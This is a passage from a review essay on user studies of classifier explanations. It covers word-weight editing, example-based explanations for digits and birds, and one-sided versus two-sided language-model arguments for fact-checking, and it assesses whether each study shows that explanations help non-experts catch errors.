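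EluciDebug's users also received a chart of the important words, like the one in the program, and the labelling group did not. Most of the difference in scores came from words that don't sound related to either sport but happened to appear in the training messages. EluciDebug's users, who could have found these words on the chart, averaged 6.8 out of 8 on them, and the labelling group averaged 2.8. The two groups scored about the same on obvious words. The test is therefore good evidence that non-experts can use this kind of chart when it is in front of them but, unlike Lim, Dey and Avrahami's test, weak evidence that they remember how the classifier works.

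Almost nobody learned that folder size affects the classifier's predictions. EluciDebug's users averaged 1.8 out of 8 on questions about this, even after half an hour with a bar chart of folder sizes, and most people in both groups got none right. This is worrying because folder size led the classifier to put much of the inbox in one folder in the email study.

People who understood the classifier better tended to end up with better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). It covers both groups together, so it could arise just because EluciDebug's users did better on both measures.

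The main limitation of all these results is that the control version lacked both the explanations and the word editing, so any advantage could come from either one or from the two together. The study also didn't count how many wrong labels people noticed, so we can't tell whether seeing a blue word in a green cloud made anyone doubt a label.

### Crowd workers delete misleading words

An edit can also improve a classifier by removing irrelevant evidence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this with a classifier that sorted discussion-group messages into Christianity and Atheism. It labelled 94.0% of new messages from the same collection correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would get half right. The classifier had learned quirks of the collection, such as the word "Posting" in the message headers, which appeared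 in 22% of the training messages. Of those messages, 99% were in Atheism.

The classifier was a support vector machine, whose calculation is harder to display than a naive Bayes sum. The researchers explained its predictions with a method called LIME, which makes many copies of a document with words removed at random and records how the classifier's output changes. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving more influence to the copies most like the original. The explanation shows the words with the largest weights, coloured by the label they favour. Like EluciDebug's cloud, the explanation can include reasons against the chosen label, but it only approximates what the classifier does.

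Ten crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, each looked at ten documents with ten explanatory words apiece and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers deleted each worker's words and retrained the classifier, producing ten new classifiers. In the second round, five more people did the same for each of these, producing 50 classifiers. In the third, five more people worked on each of the 50, producing 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

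The workers did not know about the web pages used to test the classifiers, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note in their survey that accuracy on those pages improved after every round. It improved more when the program chose documents that together covered the most influential words than when it chose them at random. This is good evidence that people without training can improve a classifier's labels for unseen items. The workers relied only on knowing which words have nothing to do with religion.

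Fixing a classifier for unseen items can make it worse on familiar ones. The researchers had also cleaned the training data themselves, which raised the score on the web pages from 57.3% to 69.0% but lowered it on the original collection from 94.0% to 88.6%. "Posting" did help to identify atheist messages in that collection, so a user who judged her edits only by the messages in front of her might have put the word back.

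Ribeiro and colleagues had no group that chose words to delete without seeing explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed. Some explanation seems necessary, though, since few people would think of deleting "Posting" unless they saw it on a list. In another experiment, people compared explanations from the original and cleaned classifiers side by side, without editing anything. Most could tell which classifier would do better in the real world, even though the other was more accurate on the original collection.

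### Varying explanations and feedback separately

In 2020 Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability*, separately varied explanations and feedback, which EluciDebug had combined. They again used a naive Bayes classifier for messages about hockey and baseball. Half of the participants saw explanations and half did not. Within each half, some could give no feedback, some could confirm or correct labels, and some could name the three words that should matter most and the sport those words suggested.

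The researchers ran this experiment twice with 180 crowd workers each time, first with a weak classifier trained on 16 messages and then with a stronger one trained on 200. Each participant reviewed 20 messages. The researchers applied the feedback to the classifier only after the session. They used corrected labels as new training examples. For each word a participant named, they raised its weight by 20% for one sport and lowered it by 20% for the other.

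| Classifier | Accuracy before feedback | After label feedback | After word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Stronger | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Feedback improved the classifiers almost equally whether or not participants had seen explanations, with a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points. This is the clearest result so far on what explanations add to people's corrections.

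Three features of this study may limit how far its results generalise. Anyone who knows a little about sport can name useful hockey words without seeing how the classifier works. Participants also identified the right sport for 91% of the messages, so explanations could do little to help them notice errors. And they never saw the effect of their feedback, whereas EluciDebug's users could watch the labels change and try again.

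The explanations were also less informative than EluciDebug's. They highlighted the three words with the largest difference in probability between the two sports, whereas naive Bayes uses the ratio of the probabilities. A word with probabilities of 3% and 2% has a larger difference than one with 0.5% and 0.01%, but the second word is far stronger evidence because its ratio is 50 to 1 rather than 1.5 to 1. Some of the highlighted words also favoured the sport the classifier had not chosen. These would baffle a reader who took every highlight as a reason for the label, and Smith-Renner and colleagues think this may have added to the frustration with the weak classifier.

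With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting. With the stronger classifier, neither affected frustration, but people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback.

### Believing that the classifier has improved

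Many participants expected the classifier to get better on its own. Smith-Renner and colleagues showed them a message that the weak classifier had labelled wrongly and asked how it would label the message now. Among those who had given feedback, 82% thought it would get the message right. This was reasonable, because the researchers had told them the classifier would learn from their feedback. But 53% of those who had given no feedback expected the same. One explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Explanations did not significantly affect how much improvement people expected.

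*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested whether people also see improvements that haven't happened. Participants checked a naive Bayes classifier that labelled textbook passages as History or Computer Science. Everyone saw the five words that had contributed most to each label. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the classifier's labels and rated its words, and a third also edited the list of words. The two feedback groups waited 45 seconds between rounds while the classifier supposedly learned from them, but it never changed and was right 80% of the time in all three rounds.

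Participants in all three groups nevertheless thought the system had become more accurate, even the group without feedback, who had no reason to think anything was being updated. The researchers found this first with 144 crowd workers and then with 94 computing students, for whom they varied the order of the passages. Some of the students may well have known about machine learning, so the crowd workers are the better guide to non-expert users.

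Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the comparison isolates the effect of being able to correct the classifier. That ability had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, trust, or how relevant people thought the words were. Because there was no group without explanations, the study can't show whether they caused the imagined improvement. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have adjusted their ideas to fit the classifier's reasoning. If so, repeated explanations could make users more tolerant of a classifier that is still wrong one time in five.

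In a related experiment, 107 crowd workers checked a program that drew boxes around faces in photographs. They thought its accuracy was falling, although it again stayed at 80%. The paper attributes the contrast to the kind of feedback, since people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most but not about whether a face is there. That is possible, but the photographs also came without reasons for the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test subjectivity directly. The abstract also claims that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in this setting, but the tests reported for this experiment don't support that. They show only that people who redrew the boxes perceived a larger drop in accuracy than people who just marked the program's answers right or wrong.

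### Steering a bird classifier

Users can also influence a single prediction without changing the classifier. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, tested this with a program that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with similar training photographs. Users could select the parts to compare, such as the beak, and see whether the program's label changed. They then accepted or rejected the original label.

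The 18 participants were mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, so the results don't directly apply to non-experts. Even these participants weren't significantly more accurate at judging labels when they could steer (73.57% correct) than when they saw only a fixed explanation (72.68%). They rejected about 60% of wrong labels either way.

| What steering did to the label | Correct decisions about the original label |
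|---|---|
| It was right and stayed the same | 90.80% |
| It was right and became wrong | 75.21% |
| It was wrong and stayed the same | 52.55% |
| It was wrong and changed to another wrong label | 62.11% |
| It was wrong and became right | 65.43% |

In one case, the program correctly identified a Rufous Hummingbird but changed its answer to Anna Hummingbird after the user redirected it. Participants seem to have treated any change as a sign that the original label was wrong, which helped them reject wrong labels but also led them to reject correct ones. The photographs may explain part of this pattern, since a label that changes easily probably belongs to a bird that is hard to identify.

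### Classifiers that count words

Most of these results come from an older kind of classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies in which people used explanations to debug language-processing systems. The early studies used naive Bayes, and only two used language models pretrained on large collections of text, although such models dominated the field by 2021. Most of the studies examined text classification, partly because non-experts can easily understand a list of keywords and suggest changes to it.

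Naive Bayes suits this kind of correction unusually well. It stores one number for each word in each folder, so dragging a bar specifies exactly what to change. In a language model, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so there is no single number for "puck" that a user could raise. People might still recognise a bad reason in the model's explanations, but a designer would need another way to turn their objection into a change, and the results for word editing give little idea of how well that would work.

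Researchers still use the simpler classifiers when they want to control an experiment. Honeycutt and colleagues chose naive Bayes in 2026 because they wanted flaws that people could correct. They reversed the weights of three words, including "hardware", so that these words counted as evidence for History. *Editable XAI* (2026) still describes a significant gap in support for explanations that users can edit. To find out what people would need, its researchers gave 14 participants a simple tool that let them write and rearrange a classifier's rules and showed the rules' accuracy as they worked.

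## When users see only reasons for the label

One-sided explanations, including a language model's argument for a single answer, may lead people to accept wrong labels. Testing this requires comparing how people judge wrong labels with and without supporting reasons. Most of the studies with email and other text did not make this comparison.

### Wrong digits beside similar ones

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two such experiments, with 349 people in total. The classifier was a neural network that labels images of handwritten digits. Its calculation is too complex to show as a list of weighted words, so the explanations were examples. A program identified the features of an image that most influenced the network's classification, then found the training images most similar in those features, called nearest neighbours.

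Suppose the network labels a sloppy 9 as a 4. The neighbours will usually be real 4s that look like this 9, so everything the user sees supports the label. The similarity explanation in the study with printed emails worked much the same way.

Some participants saw the examples and others did not. They rated how correct each label was, from 1 to 5.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
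| Participants | 165 | 184 |
| Share of wrong labels people saw | 3%, 30% or 60% | 4%, 12%, 20% or 28% |
| Average rating of wrong labels, with examples | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| Average rating of wrong labels, without examples | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Effect size (η²) | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The examples made wrong labels look more correct and made no difference to right ones. The effect was small, since seeing the examples accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.03), and even an average of 1.82 is well towards the "wrong" end of the scale. The average also doesn't show how individual ratings changed. It would rise by 0.2 if one person in five moved from 1 to 2, or if one in twenty moved from 1 to 5, but only in the second case would anyone have accepted a wrong label.

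People may also have rated the errors more kindly because the examples made them understandable. Mislabeling a 9 as a 4 is easier to forgive when the 9 resembles several real 4s, even for someone who knows it is a 9.

People also judged the classifier by its error rate, finding it less correct, less reasonable and less trustworthy once more than 4% of its labels were wrong. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect of examples on wrong labels, but it probably draws on some of the same experiments, so it may not be independent confirmation.

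### An unfamiliar script

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, had 96 English speakers judge labels for Arabic numerals and for digits in the script of Kannada, a language spoken in the Indian state of Karnataka. They included the second script because English speakers have read Arabic numerals since childhood and hardly need help to spot a mislabeled one. For each script, participants first saw a typical image of every digit with its name. They then judged 12 right labels and nine wrong ones, each shown with three similar training images.

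| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels judged right | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels judged wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong labels, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on each wrong label | 15.38 | 15.43 |

The gap between ratings of right and wrong labels shrank from 2.65 points to 1.11. This difference between the scripts had a very large partial η² of 0.77. This value measures the effect of the script rather than the examples, and each person judged both scripts, so it isn't comparable with the 0.03 and 0.05 from the earlier experiments.

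The 43% figure is probably too high. Ford and Keane counted ratings of 1 or 2 as "wrong" and 4 or 5 as "right", and they seem to have left out the 3s, the unsure answers. With 96 people judging 12 correct labels, there should be 1,152 ratings for each script, but the paper reports 1,144 for familiar digits and 1,097 for Kannada. If the 3s are also missing from the figures for incorrect labels, people caught fewer than 43% of the Kannada errors.

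Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not improve the detection of errors in the unfamiliar script, but their data can't establish this because every participant saw examples. Still, three similar images clearly did not make up for not knowing the script. To reject a label, a reader has to know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different digit, and close neighbours with the same label don't show that.

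Participants missed far more of the Kannada errors than the familiar ones, but they spent just as long on them, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. They also found the examples no less helpful for the Kannada errors.

The people judging Kannada digits were less expert than the owner of an inbox, because they knew neither the classifier nor the subject.

A follow-up with 98 people suggests that the choice of examples was part of the problem. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) chose examples that were representative of a digit instead of the nearest ones. Non-experts identified significantly more Kannada errors with these than with ordinary neighbours, decided faster, and still agreed appropriately with correct labels. Typical examples may make an odd digit easier to notice. If so, better reasons for a label could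 provide some of the benefit that designers expect from reasons against it.

### Guessing the classifier's mistake

In Shen and Huang's *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), explanations lowered performance by more, but on a different task. The researchers showed crowd workers a photograph with its correct label and told them an algorithm had misclassified it. The workers had to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four were drawn at random from about a thousand labels.

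Some workers also saw five maps of the regions that had mattered to the classifier. One map blacked out all but the most important 20% of the photograph. In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 73% of the time with the maps and 81% without, but most of them had worked under both conditions, and the photographs differed between conditions. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and different workers in each. Those workers guessed correctly 63% of the time with the maps and 73% without.

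In both experiments, the maps significantly lowered scores for two kinds of error, those where the classifier had confused two things that look alike and those where it had relied on the setting. In the second experiment, workers guessed 66% of the look-alike errors with the maps and 84% without, and 41% of the setting errors with the maps and 59% without. In one setting error, the classifier labelled a photograph of a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain". Someone who sees the whole room has some chance of guessing that mistake, and seeing fragments of it may have distracted people. Shen and Huang suggest instead that the maps may describe the classifier poorly, especially where it fails, or that maps are a poor way to convey the information.

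The task tested the workers' mental model of the classifier, specifically whether they could predict its behaviour. It did not measure whether they could detect errors, because they already knew that every label was wrong and what the right one was. A map might still help a user detect an error if the user noticed from it that the classifier had relied on the tiles rather than the object.

Examples have helped with a similar kind of prediction. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), people saw images with their labels and predicted whether a classifier would get them right. They did better when they also saw each image's nearest neighbours. But Glasgow and colleagues also found signs that the neighbours influenced people's own classifications of the image. That would matter more for a user looking for errors than for someone who already has the right answer,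 because she has only her own judgement to compare with the label.

### How closely people read

Explanations may also have little effect because people barely read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this while studying a different question in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI system that was right for 11 of the 15 students. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the plainly wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who received that explanation missed the instruction.

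The test was harsher than it sounds because it came with the easiest of the 15 cases, when everyone had already chosen the right answer and the system agreed with them. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well. However, their timings also suggest that participants often paid little attention to the explanations. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long when the system agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

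The reasons against a label in a two-sided explanation would most help users who have made the same mistake as the classifier, but these users are likely to skip the explanation because they agree with the label. The explanations in this study used red and green, apparently to show whether each feature supported or opposed the label. If so, people had evidence on both sides but read little of it.

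Spending longer on an explanation also did not make people better at judging the advice. People took about four times as long over a written explanation as over a suggestion without one, and the explanation raised the odds of their switching to the system's answer more than sixfold. Among those with no experience of AI, 76.7% switched when the system was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% switched when the system was wrong and they were right. The researchers compared these groups only descriptively, but the two figures are so close that the text seems to have persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad. Across all the conditions, people abandoned a right answer for the system's wrong one 34% of the time.

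### Reading too much into an explanation

People who read an explanation carefully can still draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a system that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation showed how much each feature had raised or lowered an applicant's score, so it already included reasons against approval.

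All nine understood which features had lowered the score. Four assumed they could also tell from this how changing a feature would affect the score. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". But if the number of loans has lowered someone's score, the system might give higher scores to people with fewer loans, with more, or with some number in between, and the size of the current effect doesn't show which. Two-sided explanations add negative contributions like these, so they also give users more chances to misread a reason for a score as advice on how to change it.

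Showing participants more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. When they saw three kinds side by side, some thought that two of them seemed to agree and that this proved their misreading right.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and shows her an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people. Half saw the feature contributions, and half saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature changed. Participants then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

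| Help before the test | Feature contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also provided a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants could have achieved this just by choosing "cannot tell" more often. But with the full chatbot they also did better on questions that the explanation could answer (80.4% against 67.6% for feature contributions), so they had probably learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group with only a note, and some of the gain may come from the extra practice. The test measured only whether people understood the explanations, not whether they could catch wrong labels.

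### What reasons against might add

None of these experiments compared showing users only the reasons for a label with showing them the same reasons plus reasons against it. The digit experiments give designers grounds to worry about one-sided examples, but they don't show that adding reasons against the label is the remedy. Removing the examples would also have removed the effect, and choosing better examples helped with Kannada digits.

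Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, came closer with a bird classifier. Sixty people without special training judged whether its label for each photograph was right, using five similar photographs as the explanation. One group saw five photographs of the predicted species, while the other saw one photograph of each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely.

| | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
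|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Correct decisions overall | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Seeing the rival labels more than doubled the share of errors people caught. Part of the increase came from extra suspicion, since they also rejected more correct labels. But they also became somewhat better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. A rough calculation with signal detection theory, using these averages, puts their sensitivity at 0.82, compared with 0.58 for people who didn't see the rivals, where 0 is guessing.

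The photographs of rival species replaced four of the five photographs that supported the label, so Nguyen and colleagues can't separate the benefit of seeing alternatives from the benefit of seeing less support for a wrong answer. Adding rivals without removing any photographs might produce a different result.

The overall gain also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The researchers drew their photographs from equal numbers of right and wrong labels, although the classifier was right 88.59% of the time on the full test set. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 ordinary photographs, those who saw the rivals would catch about 56 of the 114 errors instead of 25, but they would reject about 179 right labels instead of 80. Because they would make more mistakes in total, showing the rivals would help overall only if missing a wrong label were at least three times as harmful as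 rejecting a right one.

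## Fact-checking with evidence on both sides

Fact-checking is a classification task with two labels, true and false, so an argument for a claim and an argument against it together answer both "why?" and "why not?". A language model can write both arguments in plain prose, so readers don't have to interpret bar charts or feature weights, but it can also write a fluent argument for the wrong label.

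### One model, two arguments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations for one label with explanations for both. Each of 80 crowd workers judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection of statements that people had written using Wikipedia, with the aim of fooling others. Checking each claim took at least two Wikipedia sentences.

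The study had five groups of 16 readers. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked for each claim. The third saw a verdict and short explanation from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, but not the paragraphs. The researchers had given the model the same ten paragraphs and asked it whether the claim was true and why. To make the two-sided explanation for the fourth group, they asked the model once to explain why the claim was true and once to explain why it was false, then showed the answers side by side. The fifth group saw the paragraphs and the third group's one-sided explanation.

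GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, but for only 59.5% when it wasn't given the paragraphs. The model is now several generations out of date, so its error rate is mostly of historical interest. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

| What people saw with the claim | Claims the model got right | Claims the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
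| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Ten paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all the claims, people who read the one-sided explanation were right 74% of the time, about the same as people who read the paragraphs (73%), and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the model was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

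The two-sided explanation raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims the model got wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims the model got right. Both changes were statistically significant. The model was wrong on about 22 of every 100 claims, so readers of the two-sided explanation would get four or five more of those 22 right and 11 fewer of the other 78. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate model, that model would have to be wrong more than 40% of the time for the two-sided explanation to produce more right answers overall.

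The fourth group saw an added argument for the other label but never saw the model's verdict, so the study changed two things at once. Some of the improvement on the model's errors may have come from not seeing the verdict.

### How readers chose between the arguments

Si and colleagues asked people how they had reached each decision. When people saw two-sided explanations, 41.8% of the reasons they gave were about which argument was stronger. One reader thought the supporting side was "trying too hard to make the claim true".

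Sometimes a weak argument was easy to spot. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. To refute it, the model treated proposals for future missions as proof that several spacecraft had already been there. It also wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim that there were more than 13. A reader can reject both points without knowing any astronomy.

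Other errors were impossible to detect from the arguments alone. For example, a false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history for wins. The supporting argument repeated that ranking, while the refuting argument correctly ranked him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and the false argument misled some people.

In another 26.9% of the reasons, readers noted that both arguments led to the same answer. For example, one false claim was about "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*. The argument meant to support the claim opened with a statement that it was true, but both arguments included the fact that there was more than one sled. In several other cases, the model didn't follow the instruction and produced two arguments for the same side. This helped readers because the model evidently couldn't produce an argument for the wrong side. A model that followed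 instructions better would give readers fewer of these clues.

### Explaining what lowers the system's certainty

A designer can show readers what lowered the system's certainty in its own label, instead of generating an argument for the other label. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such uncertainty explanations with 208 crowd workers. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model with public weights. Four verdicts were right and four were wrong, and in each group two came with a certainty above 50% and two with a certainty below it.

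Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation throughout. The verdict explanation gave reasons for the model's label. The uncertainty explanation covered phrases that had raised or lowered the model's certainty. The control only restated the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could also click to open the two short documents the model had used.

To write an uncertainty explanation, a program first finds the pairs of phrases in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict and that matter most to the model's output. It then prompts the model to describe how each pair affects its certainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that also reprints the experiment, compares two versions of this method. People rated the version that reflected the model's uncertainty more faithfully as less helpful. An uncertainty explanation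 that reads well may therefore be less accurate about why the model was unsure.

In one of its wrong verdicts, the model labelled the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" true, with 73% certainty. Both documents came from tea companies that sell plastic-free bags, and one contained the phrase "not all tea bags". Since the claim was about all tea bags, a single plastic-free brand was enough to refute it.

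The uncertainty explanation gave three reasons, all of which lowered the certainty that the claim was true. One was the quote "not all tea bags", and another was a brand whose bags contain no plastic. A reader who understood the reasons had enough to reject the verdict, though she might well have wondered how the model could still be 73% certain. The verdict explanation instead listed points that could all be true even if the claim were false: most brands use plastic, a bag releases billions of particles, and these may harm health.

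The percentage was hard to interpret. The researchers calculated it from how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible verdicts, so a certainty of 31% did not mean a 31% chance of being right. For example, the model correctly judged a claim about windmills to be false, but its certainty was 31%, which a reader could easily have taken to mean that the claim was probably true.

### What people did with wrong verdicts

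For each claim, people chose either to use the model's verdict or to "do more research". They did not have to say whether the claim was true.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Verdict only restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Used right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |
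| Decisions in which people reported using the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |

People used far more right verdicts than wrong ones, whichever explanation they had. Those with uncertainty explanations used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones. Sun reports no statistically significant difference between the three groups in a separate test of overreliance (p = 0.307).

The experiment was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it can't rule out a small benefit. A real drop from 39% to 32% would matter to a newsroom that checks hundreds of claims. The experiment also used only four wrong verdicts, and a different four might have given a different result.

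Choosing to do more research is weaker evidence that someone has found an error than correcting a label is. People will choose it if they have found the error in the tea-bag verdict, but also if they have found nothing and just feel uneasy. They did not accept more than a quarter of the correct verdicts, so unease probably explains some of their caution about the wrong ones too.

The certainty figure had a clearer effect than the explanations. People used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. In this experiment, the researchers had given high certainty to equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so the figure carried no information about correctness and relying on it could not help anyone. Real systems are often more accurate when they are more certain, and relying on the figure would then help somewhat.

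### Why people used or ignored the explanations

Participants said the explanations were useful as summaries when they matched the documents. Some also used them to find mistakes, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Some participants who saw uncertainty explanations used the listed reasons to judge when to trust the system less, as the researchers had hoped.

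Others found the uncertainty explanations hard to follow, and one called some of them "very contradictory and confused". The windmill explanation makes this complaint plausible. One of its reasons for lower certainty was that the words "expended to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim. That may describe part of the model's calculation, but it gives a person no reason to doubt that the claim is false.

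Participants who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more, and those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. These correlations were small, and they don't show whether trust or use came first, because Warren and colleagues measured trust after the task. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Participants in the control group reported using the explanation in more than a third of their decisions, even though it only repeated the verdict. People's reports of what they used are therefore roughly accurate at best.

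### How documents can hide the effect of an explanation

Both natural-language explanations were more popular than the control, yet neither changed how often people accepted wrong verdicts. The documents are a likely reason.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 100 readers notice the flaw in the tea-bag verdict when they see an uncertainty explanation, but only 20 of 100 notice it when they see the bare verdict. If both groups then read the documents, and 80% of those who missed the flaw find it there, the totals become 92 and 84, so the difference shrinks from 40 readers to eight. If readers with the bare verdict read more carefully because they have no explanation to rely on, and 90% of those who missed the flaw now find it, their total is also 92. The experiment would then show no effect, even though the explanation was informative.

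In the control group, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with just over half of the other participants. The explanations may have saved people some reading without changing their decisions, a benefit that acceptance rates don't measure.

The researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false. In trial sessions, participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the model, since they could answer without it. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the model's verdict and added a five-minute limit, to direct attention back to the model's output.

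The experiment can't show that the documents prevented overreliance, because nobody saw the same explanations without them. Si and colleagues did make that comparison with their one-sided explanations. Adding the paragraphs raised accuracy on the model's errors from 35% to 43%, which was not a significant improvement. But their readers were given nearly 2,000 words for each claim, while the documents about tea bags and windmills were short excerpts beside the verdict. Short documents may well be more effective, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell.

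Documents also help only if people open them. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, only 10–28% of people followed the links to outside pages that systems gave them. Users of a product that offers links may therefore depend on the explanation much more than these participants did.

### When the explanation and the document disagree

Readers can use a document to spot an explanation that misuses it. One participant wrote that a verdict contradicting the evidence made the system seem less trustworthy, because it "had not acknowledged the evidence properly". Another wrong verdict was that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European football captain not to wear a rainbow armband at Euro 2020. The explanation tried to support this by quoting a document in which he "was among many other captains who wore normal armbands", which refutes the claim.

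A reader could catch this error without opening the documents. The verdict explanations reached one-sided conclusions, but they quoted so much of the documents that some included evidence against the label. This may be another reason they misled people no more than the control did. A summary without the quotation would have been more persuasive.

In the earlier experiment, some readers saw only a wrong one-sided explanation and still judged the claim correctly. Of the reasons they gave, 40.7% were that the explanation contradicted itself. Among readers who also had the Wikipedia paragraphs and judged correctly, 63.5% of the reasons were about the paragraphs. The paragraphs helped people catch errors that the explanation's wording didn't reveal, such as the one about Torre's rank.

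But people can also misread a document and reject a correct explanation. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times. The model correctly judged this unsupported and listed nine tours. A reader who had both the explanation and the paragraphs noticed only "a couple" of tours in the text and still judged the claim true. When people with both went wrong despite a correct explanation, the most common cause was misreading the evidence (38.1%).

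Sun adds that people agreed with the model in 50% of the decisions where they reported using the documents and in 64% of the others. Half of the model's verdicts were wrong, so someone who judged every one correctly would have agreed half the time. But someone guessing at random would also agree half the time on average, and people who already doubted a verdict were probably more likely to consult the documents. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reading them helped.

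### Whether two arguments inform or cancel out

An argument is evidence about a claim only if the model produces better arguments for the right label than for the wrong one. Suppose refuting arguments contain an obvious blunder for 40% of true claims but only 10% of false ones. A reader who finds a blunder, as in the Neptune example, should multiply the odds that the claim is true by four. If the model's arguments against true and false claims were equally good, finding a blunder would not change the odds, and she would learn nothing from reading both sides.

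The results for GPT-3.5 fall between these cases. Signal detection theory can be used with the group averages to estimate roughly how well people told the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones. This calculation counts an answer as acceptance whenever it matched the model's verdict, even if the person hadn't seen the verdict. Sensitivity was about 0.25 for people who saw only the claims, 0.74 with a one-sided explanation, 0.76 with a two-sided one and 0.91 with the paragraphs. Two-sided explanations were thus hardly better than one-sided ones at helping people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The main difference was that people who read them agreed with the model less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two arguments didn't simply cancel out, since that would have left sensitivity near 0.25.

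Each group had 16 people, so small differences between these figures mean little. Reading for longer didn't seem to help, since the time people spent on a two-sided explanation had almost no correlation with their accuracy (−0.008).

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit from conflicting explanations. It tested one explanation based on a claim's wording and another based on its social context, such as who had shared it. A claim might look misleading because of its emotional language but credible because trusted health forums had shared it. In the first experiment, on claims about COVID-19, showing both explanations improved accuracy more than either alone when they agreed, but was no better than showing no explanation when they conflicted.

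Some of the readers who saw a conflict relied on what they already believed, while others examined the explanations more critically and wanted more evidence. Wording and social context are only indirect signs of truth, so readers had little basis for choosing between the explanations. The two arguments about Joe Torre also gave different numbers and no way to tell which was right. The Wikipedia page would have settled the question in seconds, but people who use a two-sided explanation because they can't check the answer have only the arguments to judge by.

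## Arguments for and against a language model's answer

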